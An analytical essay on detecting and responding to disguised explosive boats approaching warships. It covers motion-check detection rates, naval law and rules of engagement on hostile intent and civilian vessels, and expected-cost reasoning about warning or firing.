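There are two checks. The speed check flags a boat that has recently moved too fast for its class, and the closing-rate check flags one that has approached the site too fast for its class. For a site that doesn't move, the closing rate *c* is

$$c = v \cos\theta$$

where *v* is the boat's speed and θ is the angle between its course and the direction of the site. A motorboat doing 20 knots straight at a pier has a closing rate of 20 knots. If it is only passing the pier, its closing rate falls as it draws level and reaches zero at the nearest point. Its speed is 20 knots in both cases.

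Radar tracks of USV attacks aren't publicly available, so Reifschneider set the thresholds from harmless traffic alone. The data were AIS reports from the US coast for one week in June 2023, with 95,849 usable tracks from 13,174 vessels. Each threshold was meant to flag about 5% of harmless encounters. For recreational boats, the speed threshold was 21.9 knots but the closing-rate threshold was only 10.9 knots, because many of them travel fast but few head straight for a berth at speed. Ferries do approach berths this way, so their closing-rate threshold was 28 knots. The data contained too few fishing boats to set separate thresholds for them, so Reifschneider pooled them with other classes.

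### Simulated attacks with real beginnings

To test the checks, Reifschneider built *replays*, which join a real approach to a simulated attack. A replay begins with the recorded AIS track of a harmless boat approaching a site. At a chosen distance, the *commit range*, the software replaces the rest of the recording with a simulated run towards the site at constant speed. The simulated part has scatter and reporting gaps similar to those in the real tracks.

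This design also helps identify false alarms. The boat is harmless until it reaches the commit range, so any flag before then is a false alarm. Comparing later flags with the original recording shows whether the harmless boat would have triggered the check at that moment anyway.

The table gives results for direct runs that boats labeled recreational began within four nautical miles of the site. The last three rows are for statistical models that Reifschneider fitted to harmless traffic for comparison.

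| Method | False alarms, all traffic | Flagged at 15 knots | Flagged at 20 knots | Flagged at 30 knots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed check | 2.8% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 96.2% |
| Closing-rate check | 4.3% | 94.2% | 95.1% | 99.0% |
| Either check | 4.9% | 93.3% | 94.2% | 99.0% |
| Isolation forest | 5.9% | 79.6% | 80.6% | 94.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 4.3% | 9.7% | 10.7% | 80.4% |
| Gaussian mixture | 6.4% | 6.8% | 7.8% | 61.8% |

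The speed check is nearly useless at 15 and 20 knots because both speeds are below its threshold. It flagged 12% of the boats, but most of those also set it off on their original, harmless tracks.

The 94 to 95% for the closing-rate check is not very surprising, because a boat running straight at a site at 15 knots has a closing rate of about 15 knots, which is over the 10.9-knot threshold. The threshold can be that low without flagging most of the traffic because few harmless boats approach a berth at more than 10.9 knots.

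### Why the simple checks did better

The fitted models had more information than the simple checks but mostly did worse. They combine closing rate with speed, turning, acceleration, straightness and other features into one score for how unusual a track is. Reifschneider doesn't isolate the reason they did worse, but a plausible one is that a straight, steady run at 15 knots is ordinary in nearly every respect, and one unusual value can get lost among a dozen normal ones. These models also give high scores to harmless boats that move oddly, such as by circling or repeatedly stopping. To hold false alarms near 5%, the threshold has to be set above those boats' scores, and a steady attacker may score below it. The isolation forest, which did best of the three, splits the data on one feature at a time, so a single extreme value can still stand out.

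The camera's label improved detection only slightly. When Reifschneider gave every class the same closing-rate threshold, detection of the recreational replays fell by 2.9 percentage points at 15 knots and 4.9 at 20 knots. The shared threshold did flag 12 of 151 harmless ferry encounters, so the label helps avoid false alarms about ferries. But most of the benefit comes from measuring motion relative to the site, which a radar can do without a camera.

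### How much warning a flag gives

Reifschneider counts any flag raised before the boat arrives as a detection, so a high detection rate does not guarantee a useful warning. When a 30-knot run began 12 miles out, the speed check typically gave 19 minutes of warning. It gave about five minutes for a run from four miles and little more than one minute for a run from two miles. When the run began at one mile or less, the checks still flagged every boat they scored but typically gave no warning time.

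A boat at 30 knots covers a nautical mile in two minutes, and some of that time passes before the software detects that the boat has turned in. The software in the study ran its checks once a minute, but it could detect the turn only after receiving a new AIS position report, and these often came several minutes apart. Radar updates every few seconds might shorten the delay, but the study had no radar data to test this.

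If the destroyer's captain had such a check and the approaching boat began its run at four miles, the boat would reach the one-mile limit in six minutes. The check would flag the boat after about two minutes, leaving the captain about four, and the flag wouldn't establish that the boat was hostile.

Reifschneider also tested less direct attacks. Slower or more roundabout approaches generally weaken detection, and a boat can stay under both thresholds. But such an approach takes at least half an hour from six miles out, during which a patrol boat could go and look. Going faster on an indirect course tends to set off the speed check. A late turn towards the site can still leave the defenders with a minute or less, so the checks limit an attacker's choices but do not eliminate them. Because these results could help both attackers and defenders, the public release leaves out the trained networks,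 the fitted motion models and the detailed patch designs.

### Which harmless boats set it off

Together, the two checks flagged 37 (4.9%) of 757 harmless encounters that had not been used to set the thresholds. Recreational boats accounted for 31 of the 37, and 12.3% of harmless encounters with recreational boats were flagged. That higher rate is probably the one to plan with, because a recreational boat is the most plausible disguise for a fast attacker. At that rate, a site that 200 recreational boats approached in a day would get about 25 false alarms. Whether an alarm could justify a shot depends on how rare attackers are.

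The rate was higher still for harmless boats that came close to the site, which are also the boats guards would be most likely to worry about. Reifschneider based the replays on recordings of these close approaches that contained enough reports, and the closing-rate check flagged 31% of those harmless encounters. Reifschneider recommends using the checks to decide which contacts need attention first, and explicitly not for autonomous interdiction.

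### From an American port to the Red Sea

The study's evidence is weakest for fishing boats, the disguise the Houthis use. Of the 121 replays that began within four miles at speeds typical of their class, 104 were labeled recreational and only eight were labeled as fishing boats. Those eight came from three real trips. The closing-rate check flagged seven of them, and neither check flagged any of 43 harmless fishing encounters. However, Reifschneider warns that samples this small don't support conclusions about a whole class.

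The data also come from one summer week on the US coast and cover only vessels that transmitted AIS, which leaves out many small boats. AIS tracks are cleaner than radar tracks. The study assumes that the software always matches the boat on camera to the right radar track, which may be hard in a crowded anchorage. The simulated attackers change speed instantly and then hold the new speed, which no real boat does. Reifschneider therefore presents the percentages as a comparison between methods, not as estimates of how often they would catch a real attack.

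The method's thresholds describe traffic around berths and anchored ships, so they don't transfer directly to a moving warship. A destroyer steaming at 15 knots towards a drifting pleasure boat closes on it at 15 knots, well over the recreational threshold. Software could subtract the destroyer's own motion, but it would then need new thresholds based on how harmless boats behave around a moving warship, including fishermen who speed towards it to save their nets.

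The *Tutor* was also under way. The crew's accounts don't give the boat's distance when it turned towards them, so it's unclear whether this kind of check would have warned the guards before they saw the danger themselves.

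## When the law and the rules of engagement allow a ship to fire

The guards on the *Tutor* held their fire because they took the two figures in the boat for fishermen. A warship's captain in the same position would also have to decide whether the law allowed a shot, which depends on whether the captain's country is in an armed conflict. If it isn't, the ship may use force only in self-defense, apart from police work such as stopping smugglers, so the captain has to judge what the boat is about to do. In an armed conflict, the captain may also attack military targets that aren't threatening anyone at that moment, but has to distinguish them from civilians and take precautions.

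### When a clash at sea becomes an armed conflict

The Geneva Conventions apply to armed conflict between states, and lawyers have traditionally held that a single wounded person can be enough to establish one. In *Some current (and enduring) challenges in the application and interpretation*, McLaughlin (2025) contrasts this with the view of several naval lawyers that many clashes between warships are only incidents, especially when neither government intends a wider conflict. McLaughlin, a retired Australian commodore, worries that a legal adviser who knows little about naval operations and has to answer quickly will fall back on the traditional reading. Under that reading, one exchange of shots could make every Guard speedboat in the Gulf a lawful target.

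The 2026 war passed any such threshold. According to Just Security's *Expert Q&A on Key Law of Naval Warfare Issues*, the United States, Israel and Iran were clearly in an international armed conflict. The ceasefires are harder to classify. Another Just Security analysis describes the United States as neither fully at war nor fully at peace by its own logic, because it claimed wartime authority to board neutral ships while holding back from air strikes. The United States also did not specify the legal framework for each operation. The bombing has since resumed and paused again, so the classification remains difficult.

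Most governments don't recognize the Houthis as a state, which further complicates the legal question. According to a 2025 restatement of naval law from the US Naval War College, a state may still defend itself against an armed group if the country where the group operates is unable or unwilling to stop it. The United States and Britain support that view, as do several other countries that struck Houthi forces or backed the strikes.

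### Self-defense under the US Standing Rules

American ships follow the Standing Rules of Engagement, a 2005 instruction that the Department of Defense (2023) released without its classified parts. The US Army's *Operational Law Handbook 2020* shows that military lawyers were still using it that year. The rules give a commander the right and the obligation to defend the unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. A hostile act includes force used to stop or hinder US forces in their mission, and hostile intent includes the threat of that force.

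If there is time, the captain should warn the boat and give it a chance to turn away. *Necessity* exists once the boat commits a hostile act or shows hostile intent, and it lasts only while that act or intent continues. The captain loses the authority to fire if the boat breaks off, though the ship may pursue a boat that remains a threat. *Proportionality* allows enough force to end the threat decisively, even if that is more than the attacker used. A destroyer could therefore fire its main gun at men with rifles if nothing smaller would stop them, but it could not keep firing once they had given up.

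A US captain needs more authority to defend someone else's ship than to defend their own. Outside territorial waters, the country where a merchant ship is registered has the main responsibility for protecting it. Only the president or the secretary of defense may authorize US forces to defend foreign ships and their crews. A captain who saw a boat chasing a ship like the *Tutor* would need that permission in advance, unless the attackers were pirates. The captain's right of self-defense extends to ships under attack by pirates.

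The public text gives little help with recognizing hostile intent. It includes the caution that "no list of actions will, in all cases, define hostile intent", then a list of examples, but the Department of Defense withheld nearly all the examples for use at sea. Commanders must use their own judgment and consider intelligence, the political and military situation and the technology involved. For the captain in the Gulf of Oman, a fresh report of explosive USVs nearby would be a legitimate reason for more suspicion, even though the boat had done nothing new.

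### The dispute over "imminent"

Hostile intent requires a threat of imminent force. Under the Standing Rules, "imminent does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous", and US forces judge whether force is imminent from all the facts they know at the time.

One reason for this broad reading is that a fast boat leaves little time to react. A boat doing 30 knots covers the last 100 metres in about six and a half seconds. If the captain had to wait until an explosion was seconds away, he or she would have no time to stop the boat. A narrow reading can also cause problems on land. Gaston (2017) found that most European countries base self-defense on their domestic law, and that an extremely narrow view can limit soldiers' ability to respond to ambiguous or indirect threats.

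Gaston also writes that under a broad reading in Afghanistan, international forces killed civilians who came too close to checkpoints or convoys, ran away from soldiers or tended irrigation ditches, because the soldiers assumed that this behavior signaled an imminent threat. One investigator called the way US troops used self-defense and hostile intent "one of the main drivers" of civilian casualties in 2011 and 2012. This evidence comes from land, and it doesn't show how many attacks the same readiness to fire prevented. Warships face a similar problem, though, because a fisherman may come too close to a destroyer when he tries to turn it away from his nets.

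In 2020, after President Trump ordered the Navy to destroy Iranian gunboats that harassed its ships, two American lawyers, Michael Schmitt and Durward Johnson, concluded that the harassment was not an imminent attack. Martin (2020), in *On Iranian Gunboats*, agrees but objects that they treat American positions as settled law. The International Court of Justice counts only the gravest uses of force as an "armed attack", which gives a state the right of self-defense, while the United States counts any unlawful use of force. Martin also denies that all states accept self-defense before an attack has begun. Some scholars accept only the more restrictive idea of *interceptive* self-defense. Martin considers the clause about hindering a mission hard to reconcile with most understandings of the law, unless it covers only direct attacks on US forces.

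These objections matter more for a government planning strikes than for a captain under fire. Martin accepts that a ship may shoot back at a minor attack, even one not grave enough to give the state a wider right of self-defense. It is harder for a captain to decide whether to shoot at a boat that hasn't fired.

The argument for firing on an approaching boat seems to confuse how soon an attack will come with how sure the captain is that it will come. The US definition of an imminent threat loosens the timing, which is reasonable against a fast boat, but it doesn't specify how much evidence the captain needs. The captain can therefore end up judging the skipper's intent by the boat's position alone. In May 2020 the US Navy announced that it might interpret armed vessels within 100 metres of its ships in the Gulf as a threat. That limit may discourage harassment, but a captain who waited for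 an explosive boat to cross it would have almost no time left to respond, and a boat that crosses it has not necessarily come to attack.

### Lawful targets in an armed conflict

Two manuals set out most of the rules for war at sea. Neither is a treaty, so their rules bind states only where they restate law that is already binding. The older manual is the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (1994), which Fink (2025), in *The Newport Manual*, calls authoritative but partly outdated. The US Naval War College published a second edition of *The Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare* in 2025 as a practical guide for commanders, intended to restate existing law without proposing improvements.

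Under the San Remo Manual, parties to a conflict must "at all times distinguish" civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives. A vessel is a military objective if it makes "an effective contribution to military action" and destroying, capturing or neutralizing it would bring a definite military advantage. Warships and naval auxiliaries normally meet this test by their nature. Auxiliaries are other vessels, such as supply ships, that a state's armed forces own or exclusively control and are using for government service.

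Outside neutral waters, a captain who has positively identified an enemy warship may attack it without warning, even if it is doing nothing threatening. Just Security's experts used this rule to explain why American and Israeli attacks on the Guard's gunboats and minelayers were lawful. Similarly, under the Standing Rules, once the proper authority has designated a *declared hostile force*, US forces may engage it without first seeing a hostile act or hostile intent. A captain can then fire based on identity alone, where in peacetime the same shot would have required evidence of intent, so a wrong identification is more dangerous.

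The law also treats people aboard a vessel differently from people on land. McLaughlin explains that a commander at sea looks at the vessel, rather than at each person's status and conduct as a commander ashore would. The crew generally shares the vessel's status. On this view, the civilian sailors on a naval auxiliary are lawful targets along with their ship, so a commander doesn't count them as collateral damage. Other lawyers think proportionality still formally protects them, although the military advantage will usually outweigh the harm.

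Before an attack, the captain must also take all feasible measures to find out what is in the area and to restrict the attack to military objectives. The captain must choose methods that limit harm to civilians, and call off the attack if that harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. What is feasible depends on the time available. In six minutes, the destroyer's crew can zoom in the camera, call on the radio and perhaps send a helicopter, but in one minute they may manage only the radio call. These duties also apply when a ship fires to protect itself, because the San Remo Manual defines an attack as "an act of violence, whether in offence or in defence".

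### How civilian vessels lose protection

Under the San Remo rules in this table, different kinds of civilian vessels start with different legal protections. *Contraband* is cargo bound for the enemy that could help its war effort.

| Vessel | Starting position | What can make it a target | Limits on an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy merchant ship | Civilian, but open to capture | Laying mines, attacking ships, assisting enemy intelligence, resisting capture | Precautions and proportionality |
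| Neutral merchant ship | Civilian, open to capture only for causes such as contraband | Fighting for the enemy, assisting its intelligence, clearly refusing to stop over contraband or a blockade | Prior warning in contraband and blockade cases, precautions and proportionality |
| Enemy coastal fishing boat | Exempt from attack | A breach of its conditions grave enough to make it a military objective | No feasible way to divert, capture or otherwise control it, and proportionality |

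A small coastal fishing boat keeps its exemption if it is "innocently employed" in its normal role, accepts inspection, doesn't deliberately get in the way of naval forces and obeys orders to stop or move. A fisherman who keeps crossing the destroyer's bow may breach a condition, but the breach alone doesn't allow the captain to attack. The captain may attack only if diverting or capturing the boat isn't feasible and there is no other way to control it. The breach must also be serious enough that the boat is, or may reasonably appear to be, a military objective, and the expected harm must not be disproportionate.

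The manual sets no maximum size or distance from shore for a "small coastal" boat, so it's unclear how many of the region's larger dhows qualify. A neutral fishing boat, such as one from Oman or India, seems to fall under the rules for neutral merchant vessels, because the manual defines merchant vessels broadly enough to include it.

The law is fairly clear that the crew of a boat that joins an attack or lays mines is taking part in the fighting. The warship captain's main difficulty is proving what the boat did. Just Security's experts add that an enemy merchant vessel may be attacked only while it qualifies as a military objective, and only if capture isn't possible. A dhow that laid mines last week and is fishing today may be open to capture, but past minelaying alone would not justify sinking it.

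A blockade gives a warship another reason to use force. According to a separate Just Security article, a blockade is lawful only if the blockading state announces it publicly, applies it impartially to ships of all nations and stations enough forces to make it effective. A warship may capture a ship that it believes on reasonable grounds is breaching the blockade. It may attack a neutral merchant ship for a suspected breach only after a warning, and only if the ship "intentionally and clearly" refuses to stop or resists visit, search or capture. This wording protects a skipper whose radio is broken or who doesn't understand the order, because he has not intentionally refused. The manual's definition of an attack seems broad enough to include disabling fire, such as the shots in November 2026 at a St. Kitts-flagged ship that, according to CENTCOM, had ignored warnings (Associated Press' *US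 military says it fired on commercial vessel in Gulf of Oman* (2026)).

States disagree about whether a warship may attack tankers carrying oil that the enemy is selling abroad. The United States is the main supporter of the view that exports can be military objectives if they sustain the enemy's ability to fight, including by paying for the war. Just Security's experts prefer the traditional view that ordinary trade is too far removed from military action. Under the traditional view, a warship may capture an Iranian export tanker but may not sink it just because its cargo earns money.

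The law also limits how attackers may use disguises. Attacking while pretending to be a civilian is *perfidy*, which the San Remo Manual prohibits because it betrays an adversary's trust in legal protection. Sending an explosive boat disguised with dummies against a warship would be an example. The manual permits ruses in general, but it lists vessels that a warship may never imitate, including hospital ships and passenger ships. Fishing boats are not on the list, so a naval vessel disguised as one might be allowed to watch a destroyer, but not to attack it while still disguised. Perfidy by one side does not give the other the right to attack real fishing boats.

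### The unarmed spotter

A spotter on a dhow harms nobody directly, but reporting a destroyer's position can let a missile crew ashore target it. The San Remo Manual lists "being incorporated into or assisting" the enemy's intelligence gathering among the activities that can make an enemy merchant vessel a military objective. Its examples include surveillance and early warning, and a similar rule covers neutral vessels. Under the manual's wording, a vessel can qualify even if it is unarmed. Just Security's experts also count gathering or transmitting tactical intelligence as a qualifying activity.

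The disagreement is about how much a civilian vessel must help the enemy before it can be attacked. Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *The Law of Naval Warfare and China's Maritime Militia* describes coastal fishing vessels as protected unless they are integrated into the enemy's naval force. A single phone call from a fisherman to a cousin in the Guard could count as "assisting" but would hardly make his boat part of a navy. A dhow under the Guard's exclusive control, however, might count as a naval auxiliary. Lieber Institute's *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual* (2025), by James Kraska, one of the manual's authors, says the new edition lists the "provision of sensor or weather information" among the lawful roles of auxiliaries. If the dhow is an auxiliary, a captain could attack it because of that status, without first catching the spotter making a report.

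Merchant ships in the region routinely report suspicious boats to UKMTO. If every useful sighting counted as assistance to enemy intelligence, Iran could argue that some of those ships were targets too. It therefore seems safer to count only regular reporting, or a report that directly helps an attack, as assistance, though neither manual gives such a simple test.

The decision to fire also depends on who is aboard. Suppose a dhow carries one spotter and six fishermen who had no choice about taking him. If everyone aboard shares the vessel's legal status, the fishermen may lose their protection because of the spotter's radio. If proportionality still covers them, the warship's captain must weigh their six lives against what destroying the dhow would achieve. The captain may be able to avoid that choice by boarding the dhow or jamming the radio.

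Schuler reported that US forces took the crew off the suspected spotter dhow before destroying it on 6 October. The legality of its destruction may therefore depend partly on the rules for captured ships. A captor may be allowed to destroy a captured enemy merchant ship if it cannot take the ship to port and has put the people on board and the ship's papers in a safe place. The United States also allows the destruction of captured neutral ships in such cases, but Britain does not.

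To justify firing outside an armed conflict, the captain would have to treat the spotter's reports as a sign of hostile intent. The public definition of hostile intent doesn't make clear whether they qualify. A spotter guiding a missile crew that is about to fire contributes directly to an imminent attack, but a man who watches ships every day and reports what he sees may not.

### What to do when in doubt

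The San Remo Manual states that if there is doubt about whether a vessel exempt from attack is being used to contribute to military action, "it shall be presumed not to be so used." The presumption covers a coastal fishing boat suspected of spotting. Taken literally, it doesn't cover an ordinary cargo ship, which has no special exemption, but a warship's captain would still need grounds to regard it as a military objective.

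Most countries, but not the United States, have joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that requires attackers on land to presume that a person is a civilian when in doubt. The treaty's main targeting rules apply to war at sea only where it may affect civilians or civilian objects on land, but the San Remo Manual adapts some of the treaty's ideas for ships.

The Pentagon long rejected a presumption of this kind. Its law of war manual held that none existed in law, though it prohibited attacks based on merely hypothetical or speculative reasons. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* quotes the older argument that a presumption would require "a degree of certainty that would not account for the realities of war". The manual also argued that a presumption might encourage defenders to ignore their duty to keep military targets apart from civilians. That concern applies to attack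 boats that hide in a fishing fleet, but the fishermen have little control over whether those boats hide among them.

In 2023 the Pentagon reversed its position and told commanders to presume that people and objects have protected status. The revision also added guidance on feasible steps to verify a target, according to Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*. It brought the American manual closer to the position of countries bound by the treaty.

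The presumption that a boat is civilian does not require commanders to hold fire whenever any doubt remains, and Lawfare notes that no authority or scholar claims it does. But a commander who ignores serious enough doubts is not deciding in good faith. The law does not set a percentage for how much doubt is too much. The commander needs evidence that the boat is a military objective, and signs that many harmless boats share, such as a missing AIS signal, should count for very little.

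A captain who can't tell whether an approaching boat belongs to the Guard will probably rely on self-defense, even during a war. Self-defense doesn't depend on who owns the boat, so doubt about its civilian status matters less than evidence of what it is about to do. This is sensible when the evidence of hostile intent is strong, but when it is weak, the captain can avoid the presumption that the boat is civilian by calling the shot self-defense. That could repeat at sea the problem Gaston described in Afghanistan.

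### Orders that are narrower than the law

Rules of engagement add a government's own policy to the law. Martin notes that they are often stricter than the law but can also depart from it. The American rules are permissive by default, so a commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic for the mission unless the rules require higher approval or an order restricts it. *Supplemental measures* adapt the rules to an operation. Those numbered 001 to 099 cover actions that need the secretary of defense's approval, and those numbered 100 to 599 let commanders limit force during particular actions.

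Commanders at every level may tighten rules that the secretary has approved, but they must report the restriction. A fleet commander could, for example, require permission from headquarters before any ship uses disabling fire, even where the law would let the captain decide. Commanders may also limit self-defense by individual sailors, so that a nervous machine gunner doesn't fire before the captain has decided. But they may not take away the unit commander's right and obligation to defend the ship.

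The rules on when a ship may fire are harder to apply in a coalition. American forces under multinational control may follow the coalition's rules for the mission but keep their own right of self-defense. A European frigate and an American destroyer protecting the same convoy could therefore have different authority to fire on the same approaching boat.

The Department of Defense leaves the basic definitions unclassified partly so that allies can use them to write common rules, but it keeps most of the detail secret to protect military plans and operations. An attacker who knew exactly what distance or behavior would lead a ship to fire could stay within those limits until the final run. Fishermen do not know these limits either, so a warship has to warn them clearly enough that they can keep away.

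## Choosing between waiting, warning and firing

A warning gives a fisherman the chance to keep clear, but it also takes time. At 40 knots a boat covers five nautical miles in 7.5 minutes. That speed is realistic for an attacker, since Reifschneider cites reports of 35 to 52 knots for the Houthis' purpose-built explosive boats.

### How much time is left

Suppose the destroyer's radar detects the boat at five miles, and the captain still wants to stop it at least one mile away. At 90 seconds per mile, the captain has six minutes before the boat reaches that limit. The durations in this table are illustrative, though a radar tracker does need about a minute to get a useful closing rate.

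| Use of the time | Seconds | Distance left afterwards (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|
| Build a radar track | 60 | 4.3 |
| Check AIS, point the camera, classify the boat | 90 | 3.3 |
| Make two radio calls and wait for answers | 60 | 2.7 |
| Give further warnings and decide | 120 | 1.3 |
| Aim, fire and see whether the boat stops | 30 | 1.0 |

After the radio calls, the captain has two minutes in total to give all remaining warnings and make the decision. A disguised boat may leave less time, because it gives the crew no reason to worry until it turns toward the ship. When Reifschneider simulated runs at 42 to 45 knots, the motion checks typically left about three minutes before the boat arrived if the run began four miles out, and about 20 seconds if it began two miles out.

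Warnings also have a limited reach. The US Coast Guard has tested a device that combines a loudspeaker, a searchlight and a green laser. According to HSToday, its warning tone carries more than 3,500 yards, and observers could see the lights of a Navy version at 1,000 yards. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Non-lethal weapons give soldiers more options to fight terrorism* describes loudspeakers that make speech intelligible a quarter of a mile away. It also reports that Navy policy since August 2002 has been to warn small boats within 500 yards and force them away at 100 yards.

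| Distance from the ship | What happens there | Time until a 40-knot boat arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 3,500 yards | Warning tone is audible | 156 seconds |
| 1,000 yards | Searchlight and laser are visible | 44 seconds |
| 500 yards | Warnings begin under the 2002 policy | 22 seconds |
| 440 yards | Speech is intelligible | 20 seconds |
| 100 yards | Sailors force the boat away | 4 seconds |

To stop the boat at one mile, the destroyer has to open fire at about 1.3 miles, or 2,700 yards. The tone is the only warning in the table that reaches that far. A captain who lets the boat come within 500 yards gains about 68 seconds and can use the lights, but has 22 seconds to try again if the first shots fail.

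### What a flag is worth

The captain also needs to know how likely it is that a boat flagged by the software is attacking. Let *p* be the share of approaching boats that are attackers, *d* the share of attackers that the software flags, and *f* the share of harmless boats that it flags. Out of *N* approaches, it flags *dpN* attackers and *f*(1 − *p*)*N* harmless boats. The probability of an attack is the attackers' share of all those flags:

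$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{dp}{dp + f(1-p)}$$

The probability that a flagged boat is an attacker follows from *Bayes' rule* and depends partly on how rare attackers are. Reifschneider's two motion checks together flag 94.2% of simulated direct runs at 20 knots (*d*) and 12.3% of harmless recreational boats (*f*). If one approaching boat in 10,000 is an attacker, a million approaches include 100 attackers, and the checks flag about 94 of them. They also flag about 123,000 of the 999,900 harmless boats, or roughly 1,300 false flags for each true one.

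| Share of attackers (illustrative) | False flags per true flag | Probability that a flagged boat is attacking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,300 | 0.08% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 130 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 13 | 7% |
| 1 in 10 | 1.2 | 46% |

These shares are invented because there seems to be no public count of the harmless small boats that approach warships. In every row, the flag multiplies the odds of an attack by *d*/*f*, or about 7.7. The starting odds vary by far more than that, so a new intelligence report that changes them could matter more than the flag.

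### The cost of a wrong shot and of a missed attack

A simple way to decide is to compare expected costs. Let *p* now be the probability that this particular boat is attacking, C_w the cost of a wrongful shot and C_m the cost of a missed attack. If the captain fires, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)C_w, because the shot is wrongful only if the boat is harmless. If the captain holds fire, the expected cost is *p*C_m. Firing costs less when *p*C_m is greater than (1 − *p*)C_w, which rearranges to

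$$p > \frac{C_w}{C_w + C_m}$$

If a missed attack is 20 times as bad as a wrongful shot, the threshold for firing is a 1/21 probability of attack, or just under 5%. In waters where one approach in 100 is an attack, a flagged boat has a 7% probability of attacking, so firing is the better choice under the formula, even though about 13 out of 14 such boats would be harmless.

That answer is also fragile. Each row below changes one assumption.

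| Assumption changed | Probability of attack | Firing threshold | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2% | 4.8% | Fire |
| One approach in 200 is an attack | 3.7% | 4.8% | Hold |
| The check flags 31% of harmless boats | 3.0% | 4.8% | Hold |
| A missed attack is 10 times as costly | 7.2% | 9.1% | Hold |
| A shot stops only half of attackers | 7.2% | 9.1% | Hold |

The 31% is the closing-rate check's false-alarm rate on the harmless recordings used for Reifschneider's replays. In the last row, a shot stops an attacker with probability *s*, so firing prevents only *s*C_m of the damage and the threshold becomes C_w/(C_w + *s*C_m). All of these changes are small compared with a captain's uncertainty about a real approach.

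### What waiting is worth

The formula also leaves out the choice that captains make most often, which is to warn the boat and see what it does. Suppose a warning turns away a share *r* of harmless boats, and every attacker keeps coming. The ship then fires only at boats that ignore the warning. Suppose too that the delay lets an extra share δ of attackers get through. Warning first costs less than firing at once when

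$$(1-p)\,r\,C_w > p\,\delta\,C_m$$

The left side is the harm to fishermen that the warning prevents, and the right side is the damage from attacks that the delay allows. The value of δ depends on how much time is left.

*Analysis of Protection Measures for Naval Vessels Berthed at Harbor* (Sikandar, 2016) covers a case in which defenders have almost no time to decide. It simulates explosive boats attacking a warship in port, where sentries could open fire once a boat entered an exclusion zone. In one set of runs with two boats attacking at 15 knots, widening the zone from 40 to 60 metres reduced the probability that at least one boat reached the ship from 31% to 5%.

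Sikandar estimated the effect of firing a warning shot first. A sentry needs at least three or four seconds to fire it and watch the boat's reaction. That delay reduces the protection of a 60-metre zone to about that of a 40-metre one, and the attackers' success rate rises from 6% to 32%. Sikandar calculated this from the earlier runs and did not simulate warning shots separately. The estimate covers only successful attacks, so it shows how much a warning shot increases the risk to the ship but not how many harmless boats it would save.

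That makes δ about 26 percentage points. If warnings turn away 80% of harmless boats (an invented figure) and a successful attack is still counted as 20 times as bad as firing on a harmless boat, warning first is better until the probability of attack reaches about 13%. If the ship has minutes to spare and the delay raises an attacker's chance of getting through by only 2 percentage points, warning first is better up to about 67%. The 5% threshold applies only when there is no time to do anything but fire or hold fire.

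Boats that keep coming after a warning are also more likely to be attackers. If 80% of harmless boats turn away and no attackers do, the probability that the boat still approaching is an attacker rises from 7% to 28%. Waiting to see how the boat reacts has no value, though, if the captain would fire regardless.

Sikandar's results suggest two ways to give the crew more time before firing. The number of hits needed to stop a boat mattered more than any other factor, so a weapon that stops boats in fewer hits lets the crew fire later. Sikandar also recommends having a patrol boat enforce the edge of the zone, where it can warn people before the sentries have to decide whether to fire.

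### Whether these costs belong on one scale

One objection is that the formula needs a single unit for dead fishermen, dead sailors, a crippled ship and the risk of a wider war, and nobody has agreed on one. Counting only deaths doesn't solve this, because a planner can still get almost any threshold by choosing which attack to imagine. If a missed attack would kill 40 sailors and a wrongful shot would kill two fishermen, the ratio is 20 to 1 and the threshold is about 5%. But the attack on the *Tutor* left one mariner missing, and a skiff can easily carry four fishermen, which would put the threshold at 80%.

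Even with an agreed unit, a fisherman could reasonably object to having his life traded off in this way. He has done nothing to lose his protection, and the destroyer's safety doesn't benefit him. A 5% threshold would let a captain fire on an almost certainly harmless boat because the destroyer was valuable. That is hard to reconcile with the legal requirement of necessity.

Defenders of the calculation can reply that every firing rule involves some trade-off between these harms, and that putting numbers on it lets other people check it. This is a good reason for naval staff to do the arithmetic when they compare possible orders, but it doesn't show that a favorable ratio of harms justifies a particular shot. A captain who holds fire at 10% may believe that a missed attack would do serious harm and still think that sailors should accept some risk to avoid killing civilians.

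It seems best to set a minimum standard of evidence for lethal fire that no ratio of expected losses can lower. Expected losses can still guide less serious decisions, such as whether to turn the ship, launch a helicopter or call the crew to their stations.

### From the radio to the gun

A graduated response gives harmless boats a chance to leave and gives the crew evidence about the ones that stay. The benefits of non-lethal weapons include revealing intent and gaining time, according to *Evaluating the Use of Non-Lethal Weapons in Operational Environments*, a brief from the research organization RAND by Romita Grocholski, Savitz and colleagues (2022). Under the usual reasoning, as described by Defense Media Network, a craft that keeps behaving threateningly after an unambiguous warning qualifies for further action.

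A boat's silence is evidence that it is an attacker only to the extent that attackers stay silent more often than harmless boats do. The probabilities below are invented to show the size of the effect.

The crew calls on VHF Channel 16, the common calling and distress channel. National Law Review notes that warships may ask nearby boats to declare how they intend to maneuver. If a skipper answers and then turns away, that is good evidence that he is harmless. An answer alone is weaker evidence, because an attacker can answer too. If 95% of attackers and 60% of harmless small boats don't answer, silence raises the flagged boat's probability of attack only from 7% to 11%.

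Under the international collision rules, a ship sounds five short blasts on its horn when it doubts what another vessel is doing. *Naval vessel ahead*, from the boating magazine BOOTE, tells skippers to swerve clearly out of the way when they hear a horn or warning signal from a naval vessel. A prompt turn suggests that somebody heard and understood the horn, but a skipper who holds course may not have heard it over the engine.

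A searchlight can warn people who can't hear or understand a spoken warning, and it works best at night. If nobody in the boat looks round or shields their eyes when a powerful beam hits them, that is a reason to suspect the figures are dummies. But the boat may already be close by the time the camera picture is good enough to show this.

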